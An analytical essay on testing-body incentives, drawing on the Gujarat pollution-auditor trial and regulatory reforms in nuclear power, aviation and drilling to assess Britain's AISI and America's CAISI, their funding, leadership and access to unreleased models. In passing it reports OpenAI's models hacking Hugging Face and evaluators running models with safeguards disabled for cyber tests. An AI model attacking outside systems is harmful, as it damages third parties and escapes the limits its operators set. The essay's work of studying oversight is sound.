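State and federal examiners differ in training, pay, location and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed inspectors' incentives at randomly chosen factories. The trial is the strongest evidence in this field on why inspectors misreport.

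Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to both the factory and the regulator. No auditor could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For the lower fee, auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

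The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The team randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average, by negotiation | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
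| Checks on readings | Rare | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

#### What auditors reported

The old system produced largely false reports. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers took the same readings, 59% of factories were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. They had little need to report readings far below the limit, since one slightly below it attracts no attention.

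Under the new system, factories no longer hired their own auditors and someone might check the auditors' reports, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors.

The new system did not eliminate misreporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, against 14% in the independent checks.

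Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. It is therefore unclear exactly how much each contributed, but there are some clues. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though the team had not randomised that step. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

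Higher pay can't be the whole explanation, so the prospect of losing future work or being caught must also have mattered. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit in the new system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. An auditor who cared only about this month's profit would have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before.

#### What factories did

About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Limiting the weight of readings from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system reduces the overall difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

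The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The cleanup came almost entirely from the worst polluters, because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were up to one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit learned that the regulator now knew about them, but they had little to fear and carried on.

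The team tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, under assumptions it called strong. Two years was also a short test, and the independent checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, and the most polluting factories may have been the most likely not to file. A voluntary testing scheme would face the same problem on a larger scale.

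### Four attempts to separate promotion from regulation

The trial changed individual inspectors' terms of work. Governments more often try to reform the agency itself by removing its duty to promote the industry. Four well-known cases differed widely in how far they went.

| Case | What the regulator also did | What the government changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1974 | Promoted civilian nuclear power | Abolished the agency and created a separate safety regulator | Many of the staff and rules |
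| US aviation, 1996 | Encouraged the growth of air travel | Rewrote the statute to put safety first | The agency, its staff and its department |
| US offshore drilling, 2010 | Leased seabed and collected royalties | Split the agency into separate bureaus by 2011 | The parent department |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Created an independent commission under another ministry, with new safety rules | Most of the staff |

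#### Nuclear power in the United States

The Atomic Energy Commission had promoted and licensed nuclear power since the 1950s. Critics said that it kept doubts about reactor safety quiet because it wanted the industry to grow. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and development to an energy agency. Congress was also responding to the oil crisis and wanted an agency devoted to new sources of energy.

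In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Officials had brought their habits with them when they moved to the new agency, and a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitude remained. The commission thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

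The NRC showed the same leniency 27 years after the split, although it had no duty to promote nuclear power. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down early for an inspection of possible cracks, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

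The separation may still have done some good. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, and for decades the industry's main complaint about the NRC was that it was too slow and too strict. Operators also improved their own practices after Three Mile Island, so the separation can't fully explain the safety record. Congress has since moved partway back toward the earlier approach, with a 2024 law that told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

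#### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department's reform divided functions further than the nuclear split had, though within one department rather than across government. It gave royalty collection to one office, leasing to a second and safety to a third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The reform was meant to keep the goals of raising money and opening new areas for drilling from influencing inspectors.

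The results were disappointing for several years. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau issued new rules on preventing blowouts that year, but the next administration, which wanted more drilling, relaxed some of them in 2019. Although the bureau had a single mission, it still reported to the interior secretary, who was also responsible for other missions.

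This is consistent with Carrigan's emphasis on politics. Separation may have protected inspectors from colleagues who collected revenue, but not from the president's energy policy. Similarly, moving CAISI away from trade promotion would leave it under the same president.

#### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan made the most complete change and probably saw the clearest improvement. Before 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which wanted more nuclear power. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book, the agency had to both promote and oversee the industry. After the Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary commission reported that the regulators had effectively been captured by the operators, who had far more expertise.

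The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency in September 2012, under the environment ministry. It wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures, which operators had to meet before restarting a reactor. No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 the authority refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first outright refusal under the new rules.

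Japan changed its nuclear regulator's place in government, legal status and rules at the same time, while the public was furious with the industry. Courts and local governors delayed reactor restarts too, so the new regulator's independence explains only part of the strictness. The regulator could also enforce its judgement by keeping reactors closed. The industry's supporters have since regained some influence. In 2023 parliament took the limit on how long reactors may operate out of the regulator's law and gave the economy ministry control over it.

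### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The American aviation case is the closest to a change of framing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was required by law to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics argued that the FAA had been too lenient with a fast-growing low-cost airline. That autumn Congress amended the law to make safety the highest priority and remove the duty to promote air commerce. It left a weaker instruction to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and the FAA continued to certify the same manufacturers' aircraft.

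Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft more than 20 years after Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation.

The FAA authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without the knowledge of important FAA officials. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. A House committee had already reported that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. After the second crash, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA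 did.

So removing the duty was not enough to prevent a serious failure of oversight. The duty may still have been harmful, since the FAA might have done worse with it in place. American airlines also went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, although flying became safer in most rich countries during that time.

The MAX case suggests that two other things mattered more than the statute's wording. First, the FAA depended on Boeing for information and had too few engineers of its own to check all of it, much as Fukushima's regulators knew less than the operators. Second, Congress had stopped asking the FAA to promote aviation but still pressured it not to slow manufacturers down, repeatedly encouraging it to delegate more work to them. The most recent law to do so took effect less than a month before the first crash.

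### What transfers to AI testing

AISI and CAISI do not license or charge the companies they test, so they have neither the motive Gujarat's auditors had to please whoever was paying them nor the fee income that may have made state bank examiners more lenient.

A developer can drop a strict testing body, as a factory in the old Gujarat system could drop a strict auditor. Randomly assigning auditors solved this problem in Gujarat only because the law required factories to have an audit, and AI developers have no such duty.

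Repeat testing is easier to apply to AI oversight. Evaluators could work more carefully if they knew that another qualified team might rerun one in five of their tests, and developers would not have to grant any more access than they have already agreed to. Rerunning an AI evaluation is also easier and costs less than sending engineers back to a factory chimney. Repeat testing would not help with dangers that nobody tested for. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and a legal limit for most of them, while AI evaluators often have to decide what to look for and how bad a result is.

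Honest reporting alone had a limited effect in the trial, because only factories that faced severe penalties cut their pollution. More candid reports from testing bodies would probably leave many moderate flaws in place for the same reason.

The bank study applies differently to the two countries. CAISI mostly tests companies from its own country, whose success its government treats as a national goal, so it resembles a state examiner in a state that badly needs jobs. AISI mostly tests American companies. British ministers want those companies' investment and services, but fewer British jobs depend on them, so AISI should find it somewhat easier to be strict. By the same reasoning, CAISI should be harsher on Chinese models than on American ones with the same flaws. Researchers could check this if CAISI published results from identical tests of both, which would be the closest AI equivalent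 to comparing two examiners at the same bank.

The four separations are a weaker guide because each of those regulators could stop something from operating, whether a reactor, a rig or an aircraft, so firms had to deal with them whatever their mandate. They also kept their funding when they lost their promotional role, in three cases because a disaster had just convinced politicians that the country needed a strong regulator. A testing body that gave up its growth duties when there had been no recent disaster would have neither the power to stop anything nor that political support, and its minister might see little reason to keep funding it.

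## The political survival of the British and American institutes

AISI and CAISI both still exist, and defenders of growth language credit it with their survival after 2025, when "safety" had become an unfashionable word in both governments. But the two institutes have fared very differently, and growth language explains little of the difference.

### How agencies make themselves hard to close

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is the best-known account of how agencies win a secure place in government. It studies three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Some of their officials gained what Carpenter called autonomy, meaning they could keep doing things politicians would not have chosen, because stopping them would have been too politically damaging. They did this by building a reputation for competence with several groups that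 politicians had to listen to.

Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, built a following by running experiments on food preservatives and spending years talking to women's clubs, doctors and state chemists about adulterated food. Heinz and some other large manufacturers also backed him, since honest labels hurt their cheaper competitors. When Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, it gave much of the enforcement to Wiley's bureau. The Interior Department had no comparable following and won little independence.

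This partly supports the defenders of growth language, since more people will object to closing a testing body that is useful to companies and ministers. But Wiley's supporters wanted different things, so no single group could dictate to him. A testing body supported only by its minister and the developers it tests will last as long as they want it to, and it will probably have to operate on their terms.

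Good technical work does not guarantee an agency's survival. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science, and many of them respected its reports. A new majority closed it in 1995 to show that Congress was cutting its own spending, although the office cost only about $20 million a year.

### The two records

| | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISI |
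|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2023: taskforce with £100 million becomes the institute | 2023: Biden administration announces the institute |
| Budget to 2025 | 2025: £240 million settlement, about £66 million a year | $10 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
| Budget in 2026 | October: a further £120 million | $10 million again, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Staff, July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
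| Leadership | September 2025: former GCHQ official becomes interim director | April 2026: director removed after four days. July 2026: successor resigns after three months. November 2026: still no permanent head |
| Place in government | July 2026: moves from the technology department to the Cabinet Office | Commerce Department throughout; autumn 2026: staff asked to report informally to the White House |
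| Legal basis | No statute | No statute; a House committee approves H.R. 9363 in June 2026 |

The £240 million figure comes from a September 2026 opinion article in Mint, which also gives the annual budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's yearly budget, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The estimates are roughly consistent because Transformer includes half of CAISI's loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. A two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring, though.

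A flat budget also buys less every year, especially when salaries in the field have risen so fast. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty".

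CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office. Fall resigned around 21 July, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also run CAISI. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. By then CAISI had used its pro-innovation name for more than a year, but the name hadn't secured it a director of its own choosing.

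AISI has also had an interim director, but he had useful connections as the former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

AISI faced its hardest test in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed it. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of advanced models. He asked for reassurance that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, would keep their momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that AISI would join the prime minister's own office and the Cabinet Office, while the Sovereign AI Unit would go to the business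 department.

After its department was abolished, AISI was closer to power and separate from the unit that promotes the industry. It had already left the growth-minded department when Burnham read its staff's warning to MPs, so the warning is weaker evidence that a body inside such a department can be candid.

### What British ministers were paying for

AISI's funding began before ministers attached growth language to it. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes its purpose as ensuring "public safety and human flourishing" and minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. In January 2025 the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* listed the institute among the national strengths that made the growth plan credible. Ministers had therefore found an economic use for the institute a month before they removed "Safety" from its name.

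They then used growth language regularly. In March 2025 they presented a £5 million AISI grant programme as a way to raise public confidence, adoption and growth. A year later, in reply to a written question about risk modelling, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

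In its last annual report, however, DSIT (2026) divided its work into four outcomes and put AISI under "technology you can trust", not "growth and prosperity". The growth outcome had six indicators, such as business spending on research and the number of new billion-dollar companies. The trust outcome had one, the share of adults who had recently come across harmful content online, which is unrelated to AISI's work. Multitask theory predicts that managers will neglect work they don't measure, but AISI's budget grew. Its staff may even have benefited from not being judged on how many companies they signed up or how much investment they attracted.

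The government gave both security and economic reasons for the October 2026 money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the extra £120 million under "AI Security", next to a biosecurity lab and new cyber defences, without giving a period for the sum. It says the money will keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. The introduction to that part of the package makes the economic case that the opportunities of AI depend on resilience to cyber and biological threats, and that managing those risks gives investors confidence and encourages adoption. The chancellor, John Healey, also gave the Sovereign AI programme £120 million in the same package.

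Britain also has its own competitive motive because, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, it lags behind the United States and China in building advanced models and is trying to stay relevant as an "honest broker" in AI. If so, a credible tester is a national asset for Britain, and softening the tester's findings would make it less valuable, whereas in the United States the asset is the developers. Appeals to competitiveness could therefore strengthen AISI's independence and weaken CAISI's.

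### Other explanations for the money

Security is the most obvious alternative to growth. It was the main theme of the British renaming and appeals to both American parties. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the proposed permanent centre as a way to evaluate risks to national and economic security while supporting American leadership. The order of those aims may be deliberate, since members who care only about hacking and members who care only about China can both vote for the centre.

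The year's AI incidents probably helped too. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the £120 million alongside the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also noted that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The funding was announced two days later, too soon for the PHP scare to have caused it, but the summer's incidents could have. In Washington, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had already introduced his bill a month earlier, told the July hearing that the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission".

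Developers also wanted CAISI to have more money. The Associated Press reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. One likely motive is that OpenAI wants a single federal framework in place of many state laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models. A company that wants to limit state regulation therefore has a good reason to support CAISI. OpenAI may also value the institute's tests. With either motive, its support doesn't depend much on what the government calls the institute.

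The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted private evaluation firms, whose access developers can limit and whose services they can drop. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Relying too much on private evaluators could leave CAISI with fewer supporters.

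The personal interest of heads of government best fits the contrast between the countries. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, made AI safety a personal cause and hosted an international summit on it. Burnham brought AISI into his own office and decided to chair the Cabinet's AI committee. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Both countries had the growth language, the incidents and at least some support from developers, but the testing body's budget rose only where the head of government cared about its work.

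Comparing two countries can't settle whether pro-innovation framing strengthens or weakens oversight, and their constitutions also affect how easily a leader can fund an institute. A British prime minister with a majority can usually do so through a Budget, but an American president needs Congress to appropriate the money, so even an enthusiastic one might have had to wait.

### H.R. 9363

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI a legal basis. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. Within 60 days of becoming law, the bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST to measure AI capabilities and risks, write voluntary standards and evaluate advanced systems.

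The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current amount. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, the authorisation would run from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment. The centre would be safer than it is now, but Congress would still have to renew it.

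Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why the bill doesn't provide that much. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources say a House rule blocked the larger sum because the Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Both accounts may be true, since a member who knows an amendment breaks the rules has a reason to withdraw it.

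In January, Obernolte gave a reason for the law that has little to do with growth. He told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. Kratsios agreed that the centre should have a legal basis, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, a narrower job than looking for dangers in unreleased models. He said standards would help the technology spread across industries.

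The bill would also put competitiveness into the law. The official title of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) gives the centre's purpose as "to ensure continued United States leadership" in researching, developing and evaluating AI systems. A title has less legal force than a duty, but a future secretary could cite it to justify putting promotion first. In exchange, supporters of oversight would get a body that no commerce secretary could abolish alone, which seems a good trade given how little protection CAISI has now. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

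### What might have happened without the renaming

The fate of the Biden administration's other AI measures gives a rough idea of what CAISI's predecessor faced in 2025.

| Biden-era measure | Effect on companies | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order on AI | Made developers of the largest models report safety tests | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| January 2025 rule on AI chip exports | Capped sales to most countries | Withdrew it in May 2025 |
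| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Affected firms only as suppliers | Replaced them in April 2025 but kept agencies' chief AI officers |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary advice | Kept it, but told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | None; gave researchers computing power | Kept it under the same name |
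| AI Safety Institute | Voluntary testing | Kept it with a new name and new duties |

The Trump administration scrapped the measures that compelled AI companies to act or cost them sales. It kept the voluntary and useful ones, though it rewrote several. That pattern suggests the American institute had a good chance of surviving under any name, because it couldn't compel anyone to act. It also kept its original name for more than four months after Trump took office, until Howard Lutnick renamed it.

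The word "safety" was a liability, however. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. If the name had stayed, officials who disliked it might have let the institute shrink as people left, without ever deciding to close it. The renaming gave Lutnick a body he could call his own and a reason to keep it going. It probably made the institute modestly more likely to last through 2025.

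This comparison is rough because the measures differ in much more than their names. The export rule had powerful opponents among chip makers, while an institute that cost $10 million a year had hardly any opponents. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of wording from the effect of being voluntary, since the voluntary measures were the easiest to reword.

In Britain, the renaming probably made no difference to whether AISI survived. Labour inherited the institute from the Conservatives in 2024, and that November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was promising to make it an independent body with a legal basis, though no such law followed. Growth language may have helped Kyle argue for the £240 million at the Treasury, which wanted growth from every department, but a security argument could have worked too.

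### An office without its function

Keeping an office open is much easier than keeping it effective, and a government can preserve its name, budget and list of duties while oversight gets much weaker. CAISI has preserved its testing better than its other functions. Transformer's sources said in July that it was continuing its model tests and research, and that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, was still its head of AI safety. But it had stopped publishing its assessments, some staff had left, and the administration had made its biggest decisions about models without relying on it.

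In Carpenter's terms, CAISI has survived without autonomy. His theory is that a strong coalition makes it politically damaging for politicians to act against a body's interests. The White House removed Burns and did not reverse the decision. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but they had still not resumed in November. A body that can't publish also struggles to build the public reputation that would protect it. AISI has several groups of supporters outside its ministry, including the intelligence agencies, academic researchers who receive its grants, and evaluators abroad who use Inspect, its free testing software. That may be why peers asked about it so quickly in July, although a question in the Lords puts very little pressure on a government.

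The White House became involved with CAISI earlier than the autumn reports suggest. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him about six months before October, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had prompted the plan to move senior staff closer to the president's advisers.

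Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI gained both after moving into the prime minister's office, so the second view is reasonable. But Burnham had asked AISI to publish its most alarming letter, whereas Trump gave responsibility for AI to a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff. The force's stated task is to keep America in the lead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion.

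H.R. 9363 would instead put the commerce secretary in charge of CAISI. An informal reporting line to the White House could continue, but CAISI's director could at least tell Congress which line is the legal one.

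## Voluntary access to unreleased models

Defenders of growth language think it makes developers more willing to give AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models, and more developers have agreed to do so since 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing models while both bodies still had "safety" in their names. In September 2026, the White House pressured the two companies to stop sharing new models with AISI.

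### What a developer hands over

Neither body seems to have published its contracts with developers, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements and evaluators' comments to reporters. NIST gave the fullest account of the American agreements in May 2026. CAISI may test models before and after release and do other research with developers. The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company that learns of a flaw decides for itself whether to fix it. Officials also want to use the tests to compare American AI with its foreign competitors.

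Evaluators can do less with a model if they get it close to its launch. In AISI's hardest cyber test, a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Evaluators can run several attempts at once, but if the model arrives in the week of its launch, they have little time to design new tests based on the results. They also need to have the test ready, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing that network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

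Evaluators need two versions of a model. To find out what the model can do, they need one that doesn't refuse, and AISI ran the OpenAI models in its cyber test with their safeguards disabled. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will use. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team for attacking safeguards, described this safeguard testing in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. His team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The developer gets free technical help, and AISI gets a chance to see whether the fixes worked.

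Much less is public about confidentiality. AISI has sometimes published quickly. For example, it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. At other times it has described a weakness without naming the model. Outsiders don't know whether a developer can veto publication or only comment on a draft. Even the right to comment could matter, since the chief executive of RBS got the FSA to soften a warning by commenting on a draft.

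### The Bletchley promises

British ministers used growth language with AI companies before they used safety language. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, conceded to a committee that the tone of the government's 2023 white paper on AI had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety". He said the government had since put much of its effort into the taskforce that became AISI and the Bletchley Park summit.

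At that summit, in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. This was a political promise with no penalty for breaking it. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the developers had still not given AISI this access. The safety language may have deterred them, but AISI was also only a few months old, and neither side had much experience testing a commercial product on a launch schedule.

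Access improved later that year. AISI published its early lessons from evaluating advanced systems in October 2024. On 19 November it published a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted jointly with its American counterpart. Three months later, Peter Kyle renamed the institute and told the Munich conference that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. The partnerships he praised had formed under the old name.

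Developers had another reason to cooperate in 2024. The new Labour government was planning an AI bill, and Kyle had assured executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies that it would concentrate on large language models (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). A company that hoped for a mild bill, or none, had good reason to show that voluntary testing worked.

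### The American agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI renegotiated them after it was renamed, and a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) that the partnerships were "ongoing". Neither side has explained what changed, so the new terms could be stricter, looser or much the same.

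CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These agreements are the best American evidence for defenders of pro-innovation framing, because three more developers agreed to be tested by a body that has "innovation" in its name and must serve as the industry's main contact in government.

The timing weakens that evidence. Lutnick had been speaking warmly about the industry for eleven months before CAISI announced the three agreements. In April, Anthropic had declined to release Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The day before CAISI's announcement, according to Axios, reports appeared that the administration was considering more oversight of AI models and might require clearance before release. A company that expects compulsory review has an obvious reason to sign a voluntary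 agreement first. The negotiations may have started long before any of this, but the prospect of rules explains the timing better than Lutnick's friendly language does.

The announcement was online for less than a week. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the page was gone by 11 May and that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House had explained why. A month later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to the version in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Removing the page did not by itself cancel any contract, and CAISI was still testing models in June and July.

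No report suggests that the developers wanted the agreements hidden. OpenAI was lobbying officials to preserve CAISI's power, and AI analysts told the Journal that a company might do so because security officials could decide a model was risky and slow its release. CAISI's friendliness may have mattered more once developers could see a stricter tester taking its place. Defenders can fairly say that a body developers like will get access to more models. But developers may like CAISI because it can do so little to them, as critics suspect.

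Sharing models with the American government also became less voluntary over the summer. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The executive order had promised a voluntary process that would not turn into licensing, but OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* explains that by August Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, though the White House still described participation as voluntary.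 A developer in this position will probably share its models with American officials whatever tone the officials take.

### The September 2026 interruption

AISI's relations with Anthropic had seemed excellent in the spring. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among "a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Parallel Parliament.

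On 12 June, four days before the minister spoke, the US Commerce Department showed how fragile this access was. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that treating access to a model as an export was new. Under the department's theory, an American developer that sends AISI a model could be breaking American law.

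In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, and Burnham replied with general remarks about AI's risks and benefits for national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing twice in a month. De Zoete stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it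 test models that mark big jumps in capability.

A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make US systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

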